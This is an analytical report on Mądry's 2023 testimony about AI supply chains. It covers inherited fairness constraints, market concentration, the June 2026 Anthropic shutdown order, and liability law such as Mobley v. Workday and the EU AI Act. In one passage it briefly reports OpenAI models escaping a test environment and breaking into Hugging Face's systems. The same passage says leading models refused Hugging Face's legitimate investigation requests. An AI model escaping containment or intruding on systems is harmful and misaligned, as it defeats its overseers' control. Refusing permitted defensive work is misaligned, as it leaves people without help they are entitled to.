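Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the downstream weights. The provider has reduced the influence of sex on the base model to a small amount, ε_p, and ε_v is the influence of sex on the downstream model. To restore this influence, the medical company must make ε_v much larger than ε_p, which requires large weights. If the company also wants its tool to ignore race, it must keep the influence of race, η_v, small, which limits the size of the weights. The company may therefore be unable to achieve both goals, or may achieve them only by making the tool less accurate. How strongly the goals conflict depends on C₅ and C₆, which vary with the features and with how the company distributes the weights among them.

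The experiment used Waterbirds, a standard dataset of photographs that each show a land bird or a water bird against a background of land or water. A model has to identify the type of bird regardless of the background, which stands in for a characteristic such as race or sex. The researchers trained a base model, a fairly small image classifier called ResNet18, and then fine-tuned its final layer on other pictures from the same collection. At both stages they could apply a penalty for unfairness, ranging in strength from 0 to 25.6. They repeated the base training with 20 different random starting points and trained more than 10,000 models in all.

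They used three definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires the model to answer "water bird" equally often on both backgrounds. Equal false positive rates require it to mistake land birds for water birds at the same rate on both. Equalised odds add the requirement that it recognise real water birds equally well on both.

A stronger fairness penalty on the base model forced downstream models to give up more accuracy for a given level of fairness. The kind of fairness the base developer chose also mattered more than the downstream developer's choice, and choosing the same kind brought no consistent benefit. Downstream models could still reverse the upstream choice, so testing only whether they could do so might suggest that the upstream choice had no lasting effect.

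The dataset's make-up explains part of the conflict between fairness and accuracy. The researchers chose the pictures so that 40% showed water birds on water and each of the other three combinations made up 20%. Two thirds of the birds on water were therefore water birds, compared with half of those on land. A model that identified every bird correctly would miss demographic parity by 17 percentage points, and achieving parity would require getting about 7% of the pictures wrong. The fully accurate model would, however, have equal false positive rates. This fits the paper's finding that accuracy was easier to combine with equal false positive rates than with demographic parity.

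Hopkins and colleagues stress that the study is not an argument against making base models fair, because ignoring fairness would also affect everyone downstream. Their result supports Mądry's view that a developer cannot treat a base model as neutral.

It is uncertain how far the finding applies to commercial AI. The researchers let fine-tuning change only the last layer, and a developer who can retrain more of the model may be less constrained by the provider's choices. They also gave the base and downstream models the same task and the same kind of data, to rule out other explanations. A company that adapts a language model to screen applicants changes both, which could make the inherited constraint weaker or stronger.

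Better evidence would have to come from a real product. Researchers could take a hiring tool, vary its base model and specialised models one at a time, and measure how its decisions and explanations changed. They would need access to every supplier's model, which the theorem assumes even the tool's maker lacks.

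## Has AI come to depend on as few companies as he expected?

AI has largely come to depend on as few companies as Mądry expected for its most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic connect more of the market for AI models than any other company, and in June 2026 one government order to Anthropic cut off two of its models for every user in the world. But many more organisations build base models than Mądry expected, and some let anyone download them. The narrowest bottleneck turned out to be computer chips, which his diagram of the supply chain left out.

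### The forecast

In his March statement, Mądry wrote that "base models will be few" and that "only very few companies will be able to compete" in building them, while the number of products built on them would grow rapidly. He expected that a flaw or breakdown in one base model could then affect the whole economy, and that the supply chain would determine who controlled AI.

Mądry gave no number or date, so his expectation of "very few" companies is hard to prove wrong. His evidence was also weak. He cited the 900 organisations that used OpenAI's base models, which showed that one supplier had many customers but not that those customers lacked alternatives.

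Other figures for 2023 make a better starting point. Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025) quotes an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 earned 69% of the world's generative AI revenue that year. Fortune (2024) reported on a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that put the market share of closed-source models, which their developers keep private, at 80% to 90%, most of it OpenAI's. The two figures measure different things, but by either one the market was already more lopsided than "very few companies" suggests.

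Mądry was more cautious by 1 May. *Who will provide AI to the world?*, a newsletter post he signed with Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, said it was "too early to tell" whether a few big companies would dominate. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced new products on 14 March, six days after the hearing. But the post also described three forces that could concentrate the market and keep it concentrated.

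The first was scale. A toy factory that keeps hiring eventually gets too crowded for another worker to add much, and this usually limits how far one company can pull ahead. AI had shown no such limit yet, and nobody knew when it would. That uncertainty alone is enough to deter newcomers, even if bigger models eventually stop getting better, because only a rich company can afford to gamble on the next, larger model.

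Another was data, because a company whose model has more users can collect more examples of what people want, which may make the model better and attract still more users. For this to happen, the model has to learn from its users and improve quickly enough for them to notice. Hopkins and colleagues thought neither condition had been met, since companies were updating their popular models only every few weeks, but that this could soon change.

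The last was lock-in. A developer who has adapted a product to the quirks of one base model may find it expensive to switch to another. This follows from Mądry's claim that AI components are non-modular. It is the easiest of the three to check against what customers have done since.

According to the post, competition would lower prices for customers, perhaps until base models became a cheap commodity. Concentration would raise prices, artificially limit access and make products worse, and a supplier with few rivals would have little reason to fix its model quickly when it broke down. Hopkins and colleagues did not expect trade secrets or star employees to protect the leading companies for long. Former staff of OpenAI and Google had already founded Anthropic, Cohere and Adept.

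### Mapping who depends on whom

Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2023), who also wrote the newsletter, soon began collecting data. On 21 May 2023, they introduced the "AIaaS Supply Chain Dataset" in *On AI Deployment Series*. Mądry was one of the four authors. AIaaS stands for "AI as a service", meaning AI that customers rent over the internet instead of building. The dataset came out ten weeks after the hearing, so it could only describe the market at the time of the forecast. Testing the forecast required data from the years that followed.

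A much larger study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. The researchers started with 36 large model developers and searched Google for news of their partnerships, deals and investments in every month since November 2022. They gathered more than 13,000 documents, and an OpenAI model read each one twice and recorded who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom. After merging duplicate names and removing organisations that appeared fewer than three times, the researchers had 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

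The links show that there can be several layers between a model and its user. IBM, for example, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, has used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

Google has the most connections, with 1,345, followed by the chip designer NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). If we count only the supply of goods and services, the same six companies lead, with Google still first.

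All 15 of the most connected companies were among the 36 that the researchers searched for by name, so their high rankings are not surprising. Google also had an advantage because the researchers searched for Google AI and DeepMind separately and then combined the results. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is best around the large model developers, so the rankings are more useful for comparing those developers with each other than with everyone else.

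The map also misses most ordinary customers, because small firms that pay for GPT with a credit card don't issue press releases about it. It has only 311 supply links for OpenAI, including links to OpenAI's own suppliers, although Mądry had counted more than 900 organisations using OpenAI's models by March 2023.

The links that do appear seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 at random against the original documents and confirmed every detail of 45. They could not check four, in some cases because the page had disappeared, and the last link described an agreed deal as a proposal. This test can catch invented links but not missing ones, and about 80% of the links are each based on a single document.

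### Few suppliers, and even fewer chipmakers

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by calculating each company's share of the established ties between companies. The table gives three of their measures.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Gini coefficient | 1/HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18.4 |
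| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38.2 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.780 | 83.1 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and 1 if a single company has them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares. If two companies have half each, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce it, in this case 2.

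The figure of 27.6 equal companies reflects customers' shares as well as suppliers', because every tie has a company at each end. If each tie joined a supplier to a small customer with no other ties, suppliers would hold only half of all the shares, and *n* equal suppliers would have 1/(2*n*) each. The HHI would be about *n* × 1/(4*n*²) = 1/(4*n*), and its inverse would be 4*n*. On that assumption, the score for models corresponds to about seven equal suppliers and the score for chips and computing to fewer than five. Many real ties are instead partnerships between large companies, but these estimates are much closer to the "very few" companies Mądry had in mind.

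The top 10% figures support his expectation less strongly, because a tenth of the companies in the models part of the network is about 120, far more than a handful.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join, but their evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top 10% share fell between December 2022 and December 2023, but the general trend to June 2026 was upward. The paper also cites a rise in 1/HHI, although by its own definition a higher value means that ties are more evenly spread. These results are compatible, because many newcomers with one tie each will raise the Gini coefficient even if the leaders' share of ties is falling. The gap between the largest companies and the rest has grown, as one would expect after so many start-ups joined, but these figures don't show whether the group at the very top has become smaller.

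Counting ties also leaves out their size. The researchers think weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration. Weighting by deal value would be difficult because press reports differ so widely. In February 2026, one outlet reported a letter of intent under which NVIDIA would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another expected a deal worth roughly $20 billion.

The study's search for chokepoints is more revealing. An algorithm grouped organisations with many connections in common, and the researchers counted each organisation's connections to other groups. A failure at a company with many such connections could spread widely. Among model suppliers, OpenAI has 213 of these connections, Google 177, Anthropic 168 and Meta 104. In chips and computing, NVIDIA has 165 and its nearest rival, AMD, has 48.

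So a customer who wants a leading model can choose from at least three companies, but all three may depend on the same chip designer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is further up the chain, and Cen and colleagues ranked it the most upstream of the companies they compared. Gary Gensler's comparison of an AI provider to a stock exchange might suit the chip designer and TSMC better than any model developer.

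Mądry's diagram had a base model at the top. *Unpacking the AI Supply Chain*, from the European money and finance forum SUERF, puts cloud computing and training data above the base model, and chips above those. Mądry knew that the hardware was expensive, but he didn't discuss whether the model builders would themselves depend on a few suppliers.

These companies also depend on one another. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months that Cen and colleagues studied, and Anthropic and Google in 44, with Google as both an investor and a supplier. Amazon also agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Some of the investment is circular. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which has committed to buying $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Counting OpenAI,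 Google, Anthropic and Microsoft as four separate companies therefore overstates how independent they are.

### Eighteen days in June

Mądry asked the subcommittee to imagine that an upstream model suddenly went offline. "What happens downstream?" he said, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript. He did not suggest a cause. The clearest case so far of such an outage began with a legal order, although most listeners probably pictured a technical fault.

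On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) recounted these events in a letter to the administration that August. They wrote that the government had cited a national security concern without disclosing it, and later described it as a narrow jailbreak.

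A group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

This supports Mądry's warning about power more than his warning about economic damage. One department stopped people worldwide from using two products by giving an order to a single company. It could do this because the company kept the models on computers it controlled. Hopkins and colleagues had worried that a supplier with little competition would be slow to repair a failure. Competition made no difference here, because Anthropic could not restore the service until the government agreed.

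The senators did not say how many customers lost access or whether any products stopped working. Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general release only three days before the order, so few companies can have built much on it. The order also did not cover the company's older models. A similar order against a model that thousands of products had relied on for a year would be a much harder test.

OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration, but by 13 August IBM was building it into the software its consultants use.

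A third incident showed that a customer can lose the use of a model that is still online. In July, during one of OpenAI's internal tests, its models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate, but according to the senators, the leading American models were of little use because they refused too many of its requests. Presumably, requests made to investigate a cyberattack can look a lot like requests made to plan one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* also reports that the company turned to a Chinese model. That model worked, so Hugging Face had a usable alternative, which counts somewhat against Mądry's forecast.

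### A second supplier and the same mistake

A company with a second supplier ready could have kept working through all 18 days in June. A second supplier would protect it much less against the other shared weakness Mądry forecast, a flaw that affects everybody at once, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The number of suppliers still matters. In the job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, far fewer applicants were shut out completely when employers used a mixture of models instead of a single one. A market with dozens of developers would therefore probably have a milder version of the problem Mądry described.

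No one has made a comparable measurement for the wider economy. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and simulated hiring, so Mądry's claim that hidden flaws could have effects "across the entire economy" is plausible but untested. The mapping study can show that many companies are connected to OpenAI, but not whether they have all turned down the same job applicant.

### Models that nobody can switch off

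The best argument against Mądry's forecast is that companies can download open-weight models. A downloaded copy keeps working even if its developer closes down, changes its prices or receives a government order. The developer also cannot change the copy without warning, which is a common problem for companies that rent a model.

Andreessen Horowitz found in its survey that by 2024 companies were already experimenting with such models, many of them from Meta. Much of the competition now comes from China. The senators, who were arguing for clearer American rules, described Chinese models as cheap, widely available, easy to use and rapidly catching up with the leading American ones. They also pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. That rise suggests investors expected customers to switch, but it is weak evidence that customers were switching.

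Customers seem less tied to a single model than Hopkins and colleagues had feared. *Mapping the future*, by the start-up lobbying group Engine, reports that young companies often use several base models because each is better at different tasks, though it does not say how often companies replace one model with another or what that costs. OpenAI now offers its models through Google's cloud service as well as Microsoft's.

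The other half of Mądry's forecast, rapid growth in products built on base models, seems to have mostly come true. In *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service*, Impink, Sako and Seamans (2024) explain that start-ups tend to use existing language models because building one is so expensive, which is the reasoning Mądry gave Congress. Hopkins and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which anywhere from 35% to 67% of businesses use AI in their operations. The range is too wide to be a very useful measurement, but even the lower figure means that AI had spread far beyond the technology industry. Researchers have also analysed about two million models on Hugging Face alone.

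Downloadable models bring dependencies of their own. Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same flaws, and the developer cannot repair the copies. Many people also get their models from the same place, Hugging Face. Cen and colleagues found 942 organisations within two steps downstream of it in their map of supply links, slightly more than the 924 for Anthropic. Anyone who runs a large model also needs chips. At the end of 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on NVIDIA's chips the following year, but only if the US government allowed the sale.

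A customer who leaves an American supplier may also end up relying on a Chinese one. At a House hearing in June 2026, covered in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a speaker warned that Chinese models could become the "default foundation of the global digital economy", with censorship built in. The speaker wanted American companies to release more open-weight models. China's power would come from deciding what a model learned before anyone downloaded it. This differs from the power the Commerce Department used in June, because China could not switch off a downloaded copy.

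Of the three forces in the May 2023 post, scale has done the most to make Mądry's forecast come true. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft, reported in October 2025, is hundreds of times larger than the estimates he gave Congress for the cost of ChatGPT, and very few companies can spend that much. His forecast holds for those companies and their chip suppliers, but not for base models in general, because a company that doesn't need the very best model now has many to choose from, including some it can keep a copy of.

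## Who is responsible when a layered AI system fails?

In his March statement, Mądry asked the subcommittee to suppose that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, had found a company's AI-powered hiring discriminatory. Responsibility for the discrimination and for fixing it could lie with the employer, the company that sold the hiring tool, the curator of the tool's data, or the developer of the base model it runs on.

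Mądry left the question open. American law already holds the employer liable to the applicant, and a federal court in California has let an applicant sue the seller of a hiring tool as well. The European Union has written duties for almost every company in the chain. But neither has a good rule for dividing the blame among suppliers when the fault comes from how their models interact.

### When everyone was careful

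Mądry warned that layered systems might fail "despite everyone involved fulfilling their duty of care". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming other people. To win a negligence case, a person usually has to show that somebody broke this duty and that the breach caused the harm.

Suppose the maker of a transcription model tests it on many accents and publishes the error rates. The maker of a summarising model tests it thoroughly on typed transcripts, and the seller of the hiring tool checks the whole tool against a year of past applications. The tool may still reject good applicants from one region, because the summariser turns garbled sentences in their transcripts into confident but false ones. A rejected applicant could prove all this and still lose in court, because each company took reasonable precautions.

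A court might say that the seller should have tested the combination on more accents. Reasonable care requires more of sellers as people learn how a product fails, so experience may narrow the gap Mądry described, though only slowly if companies keep connecting models in new ways.

His hiring example falls in one of the areas where the law is best prepared. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that screens out far more people of one race or sex than another, even if nobody was careless or meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". The employer's main defence is that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. An applicant normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but since 1991 the statute has let a court treat an employer's whole decision process as one practice if its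 elements can't be separated. That rule suits screening by language models fairly well, though Congress wrote it long before anyone used them to screen applicants.

The EEOC answered part of Mądry's question ten weeks after the hearing. Its guidance on hiring algorithms said that an employer would in many cases be responsible for a discriminatory tool even if an outside vendor had designed it. The agency took the guidance down in January 2025, and that April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The statute didn't change, so applicants can still sue, but the EEOC has become much less likely to make the finding Mądry imagined in his example.

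His other hiring example is harder. A flaw in a base model biases every employer's software against the graduates of one high school, but discrimination law does not protect people on the basis of where they went to school. The graduates would have a case only if rejecting them also excluded a disproportionate number of people of one race, for example. Otherwise, the same baseless prejudice could lawfully affect hiring at thousands of employers.

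### Pushing liability downstream

In a June 2023 newsletter post about downstream products, Cen and other collaborators of Mądry's explained that a base-model provider with few competitors can write terms of service that make its customers liable, and refuse to negotiate, without waiting for a court to decide who is liable. The difficulty of working out who caused a failure makes this easier, because a customer who can't show that the base model was at fault has little to bargain with.

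They wanted regulators to closely monitor how the big providers set prices, allocate liability, change their models and favour particular customers. They also advised competition authorities to be "rather skeptical" when a company at one level of the chain buys a company at another. This monitoring costs less than a licensing system, but it would not compensate anyone harmed by a failure. Regulators would also need the power to demand the relevant contracts, since many are private.

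The group kept its concrete policy ideas for a later post in *Thoughts on AI Policy*, "Three proposals for regulating AI". Mądry signed neither.

### What an auditor needs to see

An audit examines an AI system against stated requirements. Auditors can't do much without some access to the system, but companies have good reasons to refuse it. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues including Mądry and Martha Minow, therefore compares four kinds of access to determine how little would be enough.

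| What the auditor gets | What it can show | Its limits and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the company cleaned its data, where the data came from and which groups are missing | The same data can produce a fair system or a discriminatory one |
| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to aim for, and sometimes the cause of a fault | Most likely of the four to expose trade secrets |
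| Untrained model | What goes in, what comes out and how the parts fit together | Says little about behaviour, and may baffle a non-specialist |
| Trained model | How the system behaves on any case the auditor chooses | A full copy could leak and cost the developer its advantage |

Their example of an untrained model was Twitter's recommendation algorithm, which the company had recently made public. Readers of the code could see that half of a user's feed now came from accounts the user did not follow, but they could not tell from the code alone how the trained system would treat a given post.

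Cen and colleagues preferred access to the trained model, and thought "black-box" access was often enough. With black-box access, the auditor can submit any input and see the output but cannot look inside the model. They compared this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. An auditor of a hiring tool could submit a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the name of the school, and count how often the recommendation changes. The developer keeps its secrets, but Cen and colleagues suggested capping the number of queries because someone could reconstruct the model with enough of them.

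The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, similarly accepts that a researcher may need only a system's inputs and outputs to find unlawful bias. But it reports that judging the damage from malicious use of advanced AI may require much more. One person who wrote to the agency suggested copying the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

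Black-box access has a serious drawback for Mądry's original question, because it can show that the hiring tool penalises a school but not whether the summariser, the fact extractor or the base model is responsible. The auditor would also need access to each supplier's model, and testing them separately may not identify the responsible one, because the models behave differently once connected. Cen and colleagues conceded that somebody contesting a decision may want to trace the choices that led to it, which the finished model alone does not reveal.

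So they suggested adding limited access to the other three, perhaps with stricter requirements for larger companies. Developers might have to disclose and justify how they gathered their data and what they trained the model to achieve. But the authors opposed any official list of permitted training goals. A developer forced to choose from such a list might find it easiest to comply by letting the model get worse for a small but important group of people.

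This is a sensible compromise for one company's product. It is a fairly small change for a company like OpenAI, since anyone who pays for its API can already query its models. It would be a bigger change for a company that sells hiring software, which applicants normally cannot test at all.

### Mobley v. Workday

The court case closest to Mądry's example began in February 2023, about two weeks before he testified, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California software company. Mobley alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

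Mobley had applied to many companies that all used Workday. He sued Workday, the supplier, and none of the employers. His complaint also resembles the high-school example, because he has a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and software that marked down Morehouse graduates would mostly mark down Black men.

Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither because it only sold software to the companies that did the hiring. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. That July, she agreed that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. But she allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

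She reasoned that employers had handed Workday a job that people traditionally do, deciding which applicants to reject. According to Mobley, the software recommended some applicants and turned others away, which went beyond sorting applications by rules the employer had set. He had received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no person had read the application. She thought that if handing this work to software removed it from the law's reach, employers could escape discrimination law by automating.

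In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, which made the case potentially very large. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the court refused Workday's latest request to dismiss claims. The claims that survived allege disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026).

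The California claims matter because the state's highest court held in August 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be liable for discrimination under state law. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this argument "odd" from a company based in California. If taken seriously, the argument would leave Workday subject to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

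These rulings only allow Mobley to try to prove that the software discriminates, and other federal courts don't have to follow them. Still, they answer much of Mądry's question, because a company that sells a hiring tool can't assume that only the employer will have to defend it.

The agency theory probably won't reach much further up the chain. An employer delegates applicant screening to Workday, not to the developer of a language model that Workday might use, and the employer may not know who that developer is. California is testing the position of a base-model developer in a separate case, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) presents that case as a test of whether laws written for people can deal, after the fact, with the conduct of a company's models and AI agents.

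### How Europe divides the duties

The EU's AI Act combines the two options Mądry gave Congress: it sets some specifications and makes companies share some information about their designs. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nearly two years before he testified, so his testimony did not shape its basic design.

The seller of a hiring tool has the heaviest duties, because the Act classifies recruitment software as "high-risk". Before selling the tool, the seller must complete a conformity assessment, which documents that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and data governance. The employer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and having a competent person oversee the tool.

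A base-model developer's main duties are to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Suppliers of other components, possibly including data curators, must agree in writing with the tool's maker on what information and technical help they will provide.

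These roles can change. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool. The original provider must normally still cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. That exception would appeal to a base-model developer, which could forbid use in hiring in its terms and give its customers less help.

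The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act scheduled the Commission's power to fine their developers to begin a year later. The version adopted in 2024 also scheduled the rules on hiring tools for August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

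One weakness of this approach is its focus on the period before a product goes on sale. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized the assessment for measuring a system against an intended purpose that the developer defines at the start. The Act requires monitoring afterwards, but a supplier may update the base model after the assessment.

The Act also doesn't say who must compensate a rejected applicant. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, comes closer to doing so. It extends strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to the makers of defective software and components. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. A court may also presume a defect when the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove one, which would help victims of failures that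 nobody can trace.

The directive is of almost no use to Mądry's applicant. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble states that discrimination alone does not create liability. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have helped, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Congress after the testimony

Nancy Mace's subcommittee returned to AI several times. On 6 December 2023, the day Mądry addressed a Senate forum on behalf of OpenAI, the subcommittee discussed President Biden's new executive order on AI. The order required companies to notify the government when they were developing powerful new models and to share the results of safety tests. This was the closest the federal government came to asking AI companies the questions Mądry had wanted it to ask, but the order applied only to the most powerful models, and President Trump revoked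 it in January 2025.

At that hearing Mace drew "a critical distinction" between regulating the technology and regulating particular high-risk uses of it, and she preferred the second. In the hiring example, her approach would place most of the burden on the employer and the tool's seller and very little on the base-model developer. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), also shows that Representative Nick Langworthy submitted Workday's comments on the administration's draft rules for federal agencies that use AI.

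By September 2025, the industry was asking Congress to block state and local AI laws. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, which represents over 1,200 companies, urged the subcommittee to halt their enforcement for ten years. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year, which often conflicted with each other. Most of those bills placed no burden on companies because they were not enacted. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* counts over 1,200 bills, of which the states enacted almost 150.

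Neither Mace nor the senior Democrat mentioned Mądry or AI supply chains in their opening remarks at either hearing. At the December 2023 hearing, Gerald Connolly described a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer but was responding to the ruler that dermatologists place beside worrying lesions. Mądry studies this kind of failure, but the story was well known, and Connolly had given a similar medical example before Mądry spoke in March.

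At the House Oversight roundtable on AI in April 2026, Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would "put the common sense guardrails in place", according to Rep. Min's office. Several bills that would decide when developers are liable were waiting for a vote at the time, and Congress had passed none of them by early December.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI developers. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of any specific fault if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Someone injured by a layered system would not have to work out which model failed. But the rule suits a chatbot that encourages a child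 to hurt himself much better than it suits a hiring tool, because employers routinely reject people without any defect being involved.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, provided the developers publish how their models work and how they tested them. VentureBeat notes that engineers would have to confirm that every upstream vendor had published the required information. The bill would produce some of the disclosure that Mądry had raised as a possibility, but it would leave more of the liability with professionals downstream. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, worried that companies would black out too much and wanted them to justify each redaction.

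Three newer proposals concentrate on the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has a liability provision that bears on Mądry's question. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A rejected job applicant is a third party, but it isn't obvious that a poor summary inside another company's hiring tool counts as the base model's "action".

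Mądry's testimony should not get credit for any of this. The lawsuit and the European Act both began before it, the executive order came from the White House, and the later bills mostly address chatbots, cyberattacks and other dangers that his supply-chain argument did not cover. He described the problem early and clearly, but so far there is no sign that a legislator or judge took the idea from him.

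### Can ordinary law do the job?

Some lawyers would say that the problem Mądry raised is already solved. A modern car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers. If the brakes fail, the injured driver can sue the carmaker without understanding the supply chain, and the carmaker then recovers the money from the brake supplier under their contract. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites legal scholars who compare AI supply chains to this kind of manufacturing. The Institute for Law & AI proposes aiming a rule at whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For the garbled transcripts, that is the seller of the hiring tool, because it can test the whole product.

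*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar for AI. The proposal divides an AI system into layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and would make each company liable for failures in the layers that company controls. A customer would not be responsible for layers it can't control, even if a contract named it as the system's owner. This would stop the kind of contract terms that Cen and colleagues complained about in 2023.

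However, both solutions assume that someone can find the faulty part. An engineer can remove a car's brake and test it on a bench, where it will behave much as it did in the car. But the summariser in the earlier example fails only when it is connected to the transcriber. In that case there is no faulty layer, so the company that assembled the system can't prove that any supplier broke its contract.

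The people involved also know different things. A base-model developer knows its model's weaknesses but not what customers will use it for. The company that adapts the model knows the use but often has less technical skill, and the final user may know nothing about either. In their study mapping the supply chain, Cen and colleagues note that Cobbe and colleagues (2023) discuss an "accountability horizon", meaning that a company can see little of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. For example, a hiring company that has never heard of its supplier's supplier is very unlikely to have negotiated a warranty from it.

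Even a company that can see the problem may lack the power to fix it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that customers often have too little leverage to demand changes, while each supplier can reasonably say that it is only one link in a longer chain. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators will need new tools even to enforce existing laws.

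The lawyers are right about the applicant, at least where the law forbids the kind of discrimination she faced. She can sue the employer, and perhaps the seller, without knowing which model misread her interview. The reply to the lawyers is much stronger about the companies. Existing law may make an employer pay for a fault it can't find or fix, while the supplier who could fix it has no reason to look for it.

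Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East examined this problem with an economic model of two firms, one that makes an AI model and one that builds a product on it. If a weak safety standard applied only to the second firm, the first could respond by putting in less effort, and the final product might be less safe than with no standard. When well-chosen requirements applied to both firms, each could invest in safety knowing that the other had to contribute. In some versions of the economic model, consumers got a safer and better product and both firms made more money.

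The result comes from equations, not observations of real companies, and it depends on the regulator choosing the right standards. But it is a good argument for setting specifications for every company in the chain, an option Mądry offered Congress without endorsing.

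## What did he tell the Senate about persuasion and fake content?

Mądry told a Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that convincing AI-made fakes would soon be common in public life, and that one person with enough chatbots could run a whole propaganda campaign. He was right about how persuasive AI would become, since by 2026 leading models were changing people's minds more than champion debaters could. The evidence is much weaker for his example of an online "friend" who slips politics into chats about sport. Governments and companies have adopted some of his remedies, but most of the AI-made campaign videos that researchers found during the 2026 midterms did not disclose the use of AI.

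### Back in Congress after three months

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law hearing on 13 June 2023. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senior Republican. Ossoff had promoted the hearing with a video in which an AI imitation of his voice asked about AI's risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Probes AI Effect on Human Rights* (2023).

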